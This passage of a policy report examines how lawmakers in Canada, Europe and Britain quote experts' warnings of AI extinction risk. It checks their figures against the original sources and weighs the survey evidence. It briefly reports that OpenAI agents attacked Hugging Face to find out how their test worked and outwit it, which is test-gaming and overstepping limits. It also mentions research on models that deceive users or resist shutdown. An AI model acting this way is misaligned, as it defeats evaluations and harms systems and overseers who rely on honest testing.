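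Senators could also speak about AI in the chamber, in an inquiry begun by Rosemary Moodie, chair of the social affairs committee. The Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 9 June Senator Paul Prosper cited a Forbes article about technology executives uniting to stop AI-designed biological weapons. These company leaders were warning about misuse, which is closer to what Amodei told American senators in 2023 than to the loss of control that Leahy described.

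### The lawmakers' call for a treaty

In June 2026 more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators supported a statement, published by ControlAI, calling for an international treaty banning superintelligence. They asked Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the technology's development. Ronald Reagan used that phrase about nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, and it implies inspections.

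The supporters come from several parties and include the Liberals Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, both former ministers, and four Conservative MPs. ControlAI's page has listed only 13 names, but the total passes 30 because Martin Champoux signed on behalf of every MP in the Bloc Québécois, which has about 20. His signature establishes the party's position, though it is weaker evidence of what each of its MPs believes than an individual signature would be.

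A later list from AI Governance Tracker adds three senators, including Paulette Senior, who chaired the Senate human rights committee that heard from ControlAI. Supporters then made up roughly 8% of Canada's Parliament, close to the 9% of parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's British statement by May. None of the six Liberals and Conservatives who questioned Leahy and Alfour in December is on either list. Thériault's party has signed, which covers him.

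ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian lawmakers in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, who leads its work there and used to work with Yoshua Bengio, briefed 34 in February 2026 alone. In Britain about half of those briefed had signed, while the 16 names on the longer Canadian list equal about one in eight of those briefed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Canadian figures come from different dates and don't show who signed after a briefing. The Canadian text also commits its supporters to much more, which may have put some lawmakers off.

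The supporters state as their own view that superintelligent AI is not benign. They then cite warnings from Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". As in the British text, they attribute the extinction claim to others, but here they use it as the reason for calling superintelligence dangerous.

The Canadian statement also defines superintelligence by what it can do. It covers systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Alex Sobel's kill-switch amendment in Britain lists the same three abilities. The definition doesn't require a system to be more intelligent than people, so a government that adopted it might have to decide whether a swarm of hacking agents already qualified.

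### The Canadian government's position

The government does not appear to have answered the lawmakers directly. When asked at a conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026 whether he believed AI posed an existential risk, Solomon replied, "We take all the risks seriously," according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). British ministers had given similar answers in January. Solomon added that such warnings were not new, and that Canada had already acted by putting $50 million into its AI Safety Institute. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop AI that is trustworthy by design.

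Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was on the same panel and objected to people putting a figure such as 10% on the chance of extinction. He said such figures were a "gut vibe check" presented as a measurement. He also suspected large American companies of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. Gomez has his own commercial reasons to oppose strict regulation. He is right that the figures aren't measurements, but that doesn't show that the risk is small.

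Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested that week that the world needed a "technology stability" body for AI, similar to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. Solomon said on 22 September that such a board would evaluate AI models before release and check that they were aligned, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Speaking months after the agents' attack on Hugging Face, he said concerns about "frontier models slipping out of control" were real, though not new. In June of his first year as minister, he had promised less emphasis on warnings.

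On the same day, Carney and the leaders of 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They warned of serious risks to safety and security, and proposed to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed certain thresholds of ability, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). The lawmakers' treaty would also need verification, but the leaders did not propose to prohibit anything, and governments convened by the institution could still let development continue. When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he cited planned rules on chatbots and the money for Bengio.

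MPs may soon have a permanent committee on AI where they can pursue the subject. On 1 December, Legree (2026) reported in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* that members of several parties were interested in one because they were overwhelmed by separate studies of AI.

### A meeting at the European Parliament

In late February 2026 Stuart Russell told members of the European Parliament in Brussels that the world was heading towards a loss of control. He said most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies built a superintelligence, and he compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet. A month earlier, Lord Strasburger had given peers a lower range of 5% to 20%. The ranges may differ partly because Russell was assuming that somebody builds a superintelligence.

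The quotations come from PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. This is a campaign group's account of its own event, which its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, attended to ask the members to support a pause. The meeting was not a sitting of the Parliament or one of its committees. Members took no vote, and their remarks do not represent the Parliament's position.

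The members whom PauseAI quoted were more guarded than Russell:

- Ondřej Kolář, a Czech conservative, called AI "a great servant but a terrible master" and feared that "something terrible might happen" without regulation of its pace.
- Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, accepted that loss of control was a real threat.
- Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said the wake-up call was coming from chief executives themselves, and that political momentum was building towards a moratorium.
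- Victor Negrescu, a Romanian social democrat and a vice-president of the Parliament, wanted a global approach to AI and thought Europe could still influence it.

None of these remarks refers to extinction. Benifei came closest to acknowledging the extinction argument, but he endorsed only one step of it. Bricmont cited company leaders, whose warnings don't by themselves support the moratorium she mentioned. PauseAI's headline describes the members as acknowledging "catastrophic risks", which is a fair description of Benifei's remarks but a generous reading of Negrescu's.

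Fournes argued that Europe should act because, although the AI Act was not designed for the race to superintelligence, Europe had power over that race. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and German optics, a bottleneck Goldsmith had pointed out to the House of Lords in January. Fournes also answered the objection that the United States rejects global rules. He said other countries had concluded the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and a framework for AI should be ready when the administration changes. However, a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one capable country stayed out, whereas a climate agreement can do some good without every large country.

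The Parliament's formal record contains the CAIS statement because Ursula von der Leyen cited it in a 2023 speech, but she was not speaking as a member. Members can put the warnings on record themselves by speaking in plenary or by sending the Commission a written question, which it is expected to answer.

### Germany

ControlAI has published a German version of its statement. The only supporter listed on its page has been Matthias Mieves, a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, Germany's lower house of parliament. The German version is essentially the Canadian text and still names Canada as the country that should negotiate, though Mieves presumably wants his own government to do so.

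He has therefore agreed to more than the British signatories, because their statement asks only for binding regulation and he supports an international prohibition on superintelligence. He has also endorsed the claim that superintelligence is not benign. But like the Canadians, he only cites the warning about extinction. One member's support on a campaign page is little evidence of opinion in the Bundestag. The German government has taken some steps independently of him, by joining Canada in funding LawZero and signing the September statement at the United Nations.

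### Other national parliaments

Parliaments elsewhere have also studied AI, though such studies don't necessarily involve warnings about extinction. In Ireland, a joint parliamentary committee published its first interim report on 16 December 2025, with 85 recommendations, including measures on the bodies governing AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence published first interim report*. The Irish government later signed the same statement as Carney.

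The best-known citations come from places where campaigners have been active. Alfour told the Canadian committee that ControlAI had approached lawmakers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU, and the group publicises its results in English. A speech in the Japanese, Indian or Dutch parliament would get much less of this publicity, so the best-known citations are a poor guide to where else legislators have raised the subject.

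## How accurately do legislators quote the warnings?

British debates between December 2025 and January 2026 are the best ones to check, because speakers quoted heavily and many of the originals are easy to find. The table compares eight quotations and reported claims from six members with the originals. A quotation counts as changed in meaning if a listener would take away a different claim from the one in the original.

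| Legislator and date | In the parliamentary record | In the original | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iqbal Mohamed, 10 December | The full CAIS statement, dated May 2023 | The same sentence, published on 30 May 2023 | Accurate |
| Mohamed, 10 December | Hinton: "I actually think the risk is more than 50% of the existential threat" | Hinton added that others thought the risk lower, and that 10% to 20% was plausible | Shortened, which changed the meaning |
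| Ben Lake, 10 December | Hinton and Bengio called for "a prohibition on research and development of superintelligence" | They signed a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Accurate |
| Lord Fairfax, 8 January | "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs" called extinction risk "a global priority" | The CAIS statement adds a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and the Nobel Prizes came later | Shortened |
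| Fairfax, 8 January | Amodei put the chance of "AI destroying humanity" at 10% to 25% | Amodei meant something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation" | Changed in meaning |
| Lord Goldsmith, 8 January | Hundreds of AI experts "recently co-signed" the CAIS statement | CAIS had published it more than two and a half years earlier | Outdated |
| Lord Hunt, 29 January | Amodei described AI "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist" | Amodei was describing 50 million imaginary people | Shortened |
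| Lord Strasburger, 29 January | "A majority" of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | 48% did | Changed in meaning, slightly |

All eight go back to a real source. Lake's words come from Westminster Brief, and the rest from the copies of Hansard on Parallel Parliament. Hansard's editors tidy speeches before publishing them, so the record may differ slightly from what members said.

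### Amodei's 10% to 25%

In Parallel Parliament's record, Fairfax gave no date or source for his claim about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The 10% to 25% range dates from October 2023, when Amodei appeared on a technology podcast, the *Logan Bartlett Show*. IBTimes UK reported that he wanted people to consider the danger of the model itself going wrong "alongside" the danger of people, organisations or states misusing it, or of AI causing conflict among them. He saw a 75% to 90% chance that "everything goes fine", which leaves a 10% to 25% chance of any of these catastrophes.

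Amodei was therefore talking about a wider group of disasters than extinction. The group includes a war between states over AI, or a pandemic that terrorists designed with AI's help, even if billions of people survived. He didn't give a separate estimate for extinction, which couldn't be higher than his estimate for the whole group and would probably be lower.

Treating a warning about other catastrophes as a warning about extinction can greatly inflate the reported risk. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would kill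 everybody. A legislator who reported 46% as Christiano's estimate for extinction would more than double the chance he gave for most humans dying, which some people could still survive.

Journalists were imprecise about Amodei's meaning long before Fairfax was. IBTimes UK opened its report by referring to AI "destroying the world" before quoting his less specific words about civilisation.

Amodei gave a newer estimate in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the industry's slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. He said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But Axios wrote in a social media post about the same interview that the interviewer had asked for the probability that AI "ends in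 disaster". Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reproduced the post.

Fairfax's wording is easier to defend if Amodei understood the question in the narrower sense, but his answer doesn't show whether he did. His answer also doesn't allow for a mixed future, although he predicted in the same interview that many white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. The 25% looks like a rough division between good futures and bad ones. Windows Central erred in the opposite direction from Fairfax. Its headline applied the 25% to job losses and security risks, much as Senator Blumenthal had linked Altman's warning to employment.

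Fairfax overstated Amodei's warning, which put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at up to 25%. By September 2026, Alex Sobel was attributing Amodei's range to AI company chiefs in general. Sobel had some basis for citing more than one, since Axios reported that Elon Musk had put his own figure as high as 20%.

### Hinton's figure of more than 50%

Mohamed quoted Hinton's words almost exactly but left out the qualification that followed. Hinton made the remark in June 2024 during a recorded session with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He immediately added that he didn't usually give that figure, because other people thought the risk was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, he considered 10% to 20% plausible.

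Hinton gave two estimates. The higher one was his own impression. He preferred the lower one, which was less than half as high, because it allowed for the chance that he was wrong and his colleagues were right. Mohamed told MPs only about the higher estimate, so they heard that one of the world's leading AI scientists thought disaster more likely than not.

Citing the higher figure can be defended if listeners know that it is unadjusted. Anyone combining several experts' opinions would prefer independent views, because experts who have already adjusted their estimates towards each other's will seem to agree more than they do. Mohamed presented the figure as an authority's finding, straight after calling loss of control "the stated concern of the scientists who build this technology", according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

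Mohamed could have quoted the rest of the answer, since he was opening the debate and had more than 20 minutes, including interruptions. He may never have seen it. The page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also ends the quotation after "more than 50 percent", though it is not clear where he found it.

Sources also differ on what the lower range, 10% to 20%, measures. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it as Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades. TechSpot quotes him giving the same range as the chance that AI systems will "take over", and calling this "just a wild guess". AI could take control without killing everyone, so a legislator who cites the range should specify which event it refers to. Bernie Sanders, who cited the lower range to the US Senate in December 2026, came much closer to Hinton's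 considered view than Mohamed did.

### "Recently"

Goldsmith quoted the CAIS statement correctly but told peers that experts had signed it "recently", when they had signed it two years and seven months earlier. He may just have been speaking loosely, but the date matters because the field changes so quickly.

A listener would assume that the signatories were reacting to the AI systems of late 2025 and still held the same jobs. For example, the Center for AI Safety lists Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, a post he has since left. The listener also would not learn how long the executives who signed had kept building more powerful models afterward.

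The warning was still current when Goldsmith spoke. Hinton and Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition less than three months earlier, and he could accurately have described that call as recent.

Goldsmith then cited the institute's pause letter, also without a date, and told peers that it called for "a moratorium on the next generation of AI until we know more about it". In March 2023 the next generation meant systems more powerful than GPT-4. By the time he spoke, companies had long since built those systems and another generation after them. His "until we know more" has some basis in the letter, whose signatories wrote that powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". But peers couldn't have known from his summary that the pause might have lasted only six months, or that companies were already selling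 the systems it was meant to delay.

### "Nobel Prize winners"

Hinton and Demis Hassabis signed the CAIS statement in May 2023, before either had won a Nobel Prize. In 2024, Hinton won the physics prize and Hassabis shared the chemistry prize. CAIS listed Hinton as an emeritus professor in Toronto and Hassabis as chief executive of Google DeepMind. It did mention the 2007 Turing Award of another signatory, Joseph Sifakis.

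Fairfax's description is therefore true of the two men now, but it can mislead people about their standing when they signed. A listener might assume that they were already Nobel laureates, but they received their prizes more than a year later.

This exaggerates Hinton's standing less than it might seem, because he already had a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, which is much closer to the subject of the warning than a physics prize is. Most people have never heard of the Turing Award, which is presumably why campaigners prefer to mention the Nobel. The Nobel committees honoured Hinton for his work on neural networks and Hassabis for predicting the structures of proteins, not for either man's views on human extinction.

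Fairfax's list of "Nobel Prize winners, leading AI scientists and CEOs" also makes the support sound broader than it was, because Hassabis belongs to all three groups and Hinton to the first two. ControlAI, which helped Fairfax prepare the speech, uses nearly the same list in its campaign statement.

Legislators can avoid the problem with a few extra words, such as "signatories who have since won Nobel Prizes". They don't need the extra words when describing Hinton today. According to a Senate of Canada transcript, the chair of a Canadian committee welcomed him in February 2026 as "the 2024 Nobel laureate in physics", which was accurate. Goldsmith's claim that Nobel Prize winners "are warning" of extinction is also accurate, because Hinton was still giving the warning.

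### Harmless cuts and altered claims

Peers had about four minutes each in the debate of 29 January, so some had to shorten their quotations. The length of a cut doesn't reliably indicate how much it changes the meaning. Fairfax left out the last ten words of the CAIS statement, but what remained was still a call to make the risk a global priority.

Fairfax left out two important words when he quoted a warning by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, in his speech. The question Fairfax had tabled for the debate quoted McCallum on "potential future risks" from autonomous AI, but the quotation in the speech started at "risks". This made McCallum sound as though he was describing a danger that already existed.

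Hunt's cut made less difference. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage from Amodei's essay, in which he asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appeared in about 2027, with 50 million people who were all more capable than any Nobel laureate. Hunt applied the description directly to AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament. Amodei meant the country as an analogy for AI, so Hunt kept the main idea, though he made it less forceful by leaving out the 50 million. In the same debate, the Bishop of Hereford made a harmless error when he called another of Amodei's essays, *Machines of Loving Grace*, "machines of love and grace".

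Strasburger's "majority" is a small exaggeration. In the 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two academic AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. His phrase "as bad as human extinction" was accurate, since the question wasn't limited to extinction itself. But the question was about AI in general, while he told peers it was about superintelligence. The researchers asked about extinction in more than one way, so his "majority" may come from a different question.

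Turning the CAIS statement into a prediction that AI will probably kill everyone would be a much more serious change. The signatories made no such prediction. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign, because a 1% chance of everybody dying might well deserve to be a global priority. Mohamed, Fairfax and Goldsmith all kept the word "risk" when they quoted the statement, and none claimed that the signatories thought extinction likely.

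After quoting the statement, Goldsmith and Fairfax both asked for a ban on superintelligence, but they presented this as their own request, not the signatories'. Some listeners may have missed the distinction, since moving quickly from a list of famous names to a demand can suggest that those people support it. Lake avoided this problem by citing a ban that Hinton and Bengio had actually called for. He added the word "research" and described the condition of strong public support as "democratic control", but kept the main conditions for lifting the ban.

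In Washington, Greg Casar altered the claim when he said that Altman and Amodei had signed statements that AI could become "as dangerous as nuclear weapons".

### The limits of the sample

Eight examples can show which kinds of mistake legislators make, but not how often they make them. All eight come from Britain, within a period of about seven weeks. In each case the original was available and the claim was important, so errors may be more or less common in these quotations than in others.

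All six speakers wanted tighter control of AI, and most of their errors made the danger seem greater, the warning more recent or the support wider. Speakers tend to make mistakes that help their case, and a sample of those who dismiss the risk might contain errors in the other direction, so this pattern doesn't show that people who fear extinction are less careful than others.

A speaker could quote every scientist accurately and still, through the choice of whom to quote, give a false idea of how far scientists agree. Mohamed quoted Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who all think the danger is serious. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI posed an existential risk, three said no, though five people are far too few to represent the field. Before the debate of 8 January, the House of Lords Library had told peers that experts disagreed about "when, if ever" AI systems that actively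 undermine human control would become a significant risk.

The eight examples aren't independent. Three come from the CAIS statement and two from Amodei, and Fairfax, Hunt and Mohamed all thanked campaign groups for their help. If a widely used briefing contains a truncated quotation or an outdated figure, many speeches can repeat the mistake, even if each speaker copies the briefing accurately.

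## Do the warnings justify the policies they are cited for?

A legislator can quote every warning accurately and still fail to justify a policy. In January 2026 Lord Goldsmith went from the signatures on the CAIS statement to a request for a prohibition on superintelligence within one speech, and many of the legislators who want new laws have argued in much the same way. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

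1. Relevant experts warn that AI could cause human extinction.
2. Their warning is good evidence that the risk is serious.
3. A risk this serious calls for government action.
4. The proposed measure would reduce the risk.

Legislators who argue this way conclude that the government should adopt the measure. That doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a measure can reduce a risk and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, or work less well than an alternative. They presumably also believe that their measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though few have tried to show it.

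### Are the people who warn experts on extinction?

The CAIS statement shows that experts have given the warning, but it is harder to judge how much weight their opinion deserves. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, thought that citing an expert was a reasonable way to support a claim as long as the speaker could answer certain questions about it. The three that matter most here are whether the person is an expert on this particular matter, whether other experts agree, and what evidence they have.

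No single field covers extinction from AI. Hinton knows as much as anybody about how neural networks learn, but he has no special knowledge of how diseases spread, how well armies guard their weapons or how governments behave in an emergency, all of which also affect whether an AI system could kill everyone. Grace, Stewart and colleagues cautioned in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical influences on AI's future. Users of the website Metaculus, who do practise forecasting, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

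People who specialise in AI's dangers are closer to being experts on this matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge, experience or research in identifying, assessing or addressing AI's harms. A scientist who has spent a career improving image recognition might not qualify. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

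One problem with relying on specialists is that people often choose to study extinction because they already fear it. A survey at a public event at Harvard suggests how much this kind of selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at around 50%. AI researchers who had answered a very similar question gave a median of 5%.

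International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

### What surveys of AI researchers have found

The best evidence on whether other experts agree comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It sent the last two surveys to people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked how likely they thought AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak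 a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey, published September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

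Neither survey measured the probability of extinction alone. A respondent who expected machines to take power permanently but leave people alive would have counted that outcome too, so a legislator who cites these figures as estimates of extinction risk overstates what they measure. The question also set no deadline.

The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only two percentage points, so the doubling probably exaggerates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers. In the later survey, 51% of respondents across all versions of the question gave a probability of at least 10%. If a few more of them had chosen 5%, the median might not have moved at all.

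Researchers also seem to have answered rather loosely. In 2023 AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups, and 1,321 people received the general one in the table. Another group was asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice that of the general group, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Individual answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

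Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If sceptics often declined, the published figures are too high.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This last result is persuasive evidence that people already interested in extinction did not create the finding. But it doesn't cover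 the 85% who never replied, a share that rose to 90% in 2024.

Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that they were not especially concerned about existential risk. When researchers could name any worry, only 3% gave existential risk as their main one. The response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts. These answers are compatible with taking the risk seriously, since someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and still worry more, day to day, about false information. In AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

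In both years, at least half the researchers who replied to AI Impacts put the risk at 5% or more, so Hinton and Bengio are not alone in their concern. But the surveys don't support a legislator who implies that AI researchers generally share Hinton's personal impression that the risk is more than 50%.

### The sceptics and the evidence

Yann LeCun puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. An appeal to authority cannot settle which of them is right, so the question has to be decided on the reasons they give.

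*The Economics of p(doom)* sums up LeCun's position as "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". He argues that intelligence does not produce a desire to dominate, which people have because they evolved as social animals. He expects engineers to give AI systems safe objectives and improve the systems gradually, as they did with jet engines.

The usual reply is that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system an objective reliably. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to find out how their test worked and outwit it, according to an investigation described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They did not need to want to dominate anyone to do this. Another part of the reply is that engineers made jet engines safer by studying crashes, and nobody would be left to study an accident that killed everyone. A sceptic can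 fairly answer that the attack on Hugging Face was the kind of small failure engineers learn from.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the warnings on different grounds. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she said that a scientific claim must be something people can "prove or disprove", and she compared claims that fail this test to religious arguments. Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they have been testing several steps in the argument, such as whether models deceive their users, resist shutdown or help people make dangerous viruses.

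The biological step has drawn the most specific criticism. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, said a design for a virus is a long way from a working virus. Temperature, order and environment all have to be right, he said, and "if one piece is out of the place, the whole thing collapses". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a much smarter AI could trick a person into building the virus for it. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested it could use an automated laboratory.

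Xing's objection weakens the claim of extinction more than it weakens warnings of catastrophe. A virus that works badly might still kill millions, but killing everyone would require one that works extremely well, or several other weapons. Larsen and Soares both answer him by assuming an AI far more capable than today's, so the argument again depends on whether anyone can build such an AI.

Even some people who give the strongest warnings do not claim that existing systems are the danger. Evan Hubinger said that "the risk from present models is low" in the same week that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. His estimate therefore concerns systems nobody has built yet, and this summer's hacking incidents can support it only indirectly.

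Other insiders gave much higher figures in 2026. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not agree to slow down. Both estimates appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). A legislator who cited these figures alongside Hubinger's 10% would be combining estimates of three different things.

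The answers to Walton's questions are therefore mixed. The warnings are good evidence that the risk is more than negligible, because many well-informed people take it seriously and can describe how it might happen, but they are poor evidence for any particular probability.

### What company leaders' warnings are worth

Legislators often find a company leader's warning especially convincing because it seems to go against the leader's own interest. Critics suspect the warning is marketing, or a bid for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

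These explanations predict different conduct. A leader who sincerely fears extinction should be willing to make some sacrifice to prevent it. One who is only marketing should warn freely but resist any rule that delays a product. One who wants to hinder rivals should keep asking for licensing requirements.

Altman's record doesn't fit any of these neatly. In May 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency. At a hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked him what would happen if America adopted a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

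Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman could in principle reject a clumsy system and still want a narrow licence. But requiring a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, and he did not ask for such an agency again. His answer is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden rivals with paperwork. It is also hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of extinction, unless he had decided that the risk was smaller or that regulators would make it worse. The simplest explanation may be that he adapted to his audience. In 2023 senators of both parties were inviting him to propose rules, and by 2025 the Senate and the White House were mostly interested in beating China.

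The companies' positions shifted again on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. SMARTmania reports that Irving thought this was too little, because the companies were exaggerating their need to coordinate and each could have stopped on its own. OpenAI then postponed one powerful model, but both companies kept releasing others to win customers. Amodei later announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. That is the strongest evidence of sincerity so far, because a halt costs a company money and gives its competitors time to catch up.

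Anthropic also planned to warn potential investors, before selling shares to the public, that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks", according to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a report by the Turkish outlet Yeni Akit. Companies routinely tell investors about remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning would be weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

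Employees have fewer reasons to exaggerate than their chief executives, but they still have a stake in the matter. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advised viewers of one interview to be suspicious of her because an AI company paid her salary. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded that interview and 21 others, and had published 12 of them by the autumn. It admitted that it had found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. In the same series, Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk.

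None of this shows what executives privately believe, but legislators don't need to know. Even if every chief executive were lying, legislators could still cite Hinton, Bengio and the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey. Executives are most useful as witnesses on what they know better than outsiders, such as what their companies plan to build and whether they have a method for controlling it. They have no such advantage in estimating the probability of extinction.

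### When a small chance is enough

Lord Ravensdale argued in 2023 that a terrible enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the same principle. With about 8.3 billion people alive, if AI had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would still be 8.3 million. That probability is far below the median in any AI Impacts survey. A legislator can therefore take the sceptics seriously and still want the government to act. Only somebody who shares LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero can dismiss the risk altogether.

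The same arithmetic would justify action against any disaster, however fanciful, that would kill enough people. Applying the principle therefore requires an independent reason to believe that the danger is real. For AI, the warnings are one such reason, as are the experiments and incidents that support parts of the argument.

It also leaves out what people would lose by holding AI back. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These views are consistent, because a technology can offer large benefits and also carry a small chance of ruin. Slowing it down to avoid the ruin also delays new medicines and economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats this as a trade-off and asks what probability of doom a benevolent planner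 should accept in return for faster growth. Legislators have hardly discussed that question, although anyone who proposes a pause implicitly answers it.

People who work on national security may be more cautious than most legislators assume. A majority of those surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, supported the survey. The respondents were also estimating the risk of a catastrophe, which need not mean human extinction.

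"Government action" can mean anything from studying the risk to imprisoning developers for life. Even Baroness Stowell's committee, which thought fears of extinction were exaggerated, wanted ministers to monitor the possibility. So it is easy to argue for some government action, but that argument gives little support to any drastic measure.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

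In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. Stowell had made a similar complaint in the Lords. If they were right, a legislator who cites the CAIS statement might, even if the warning is true, do damage by drawing attention away from fraud, biased decisions and chatbots that harm children.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then measured how concerned they were about each kind of risk. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every experiment, people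 were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

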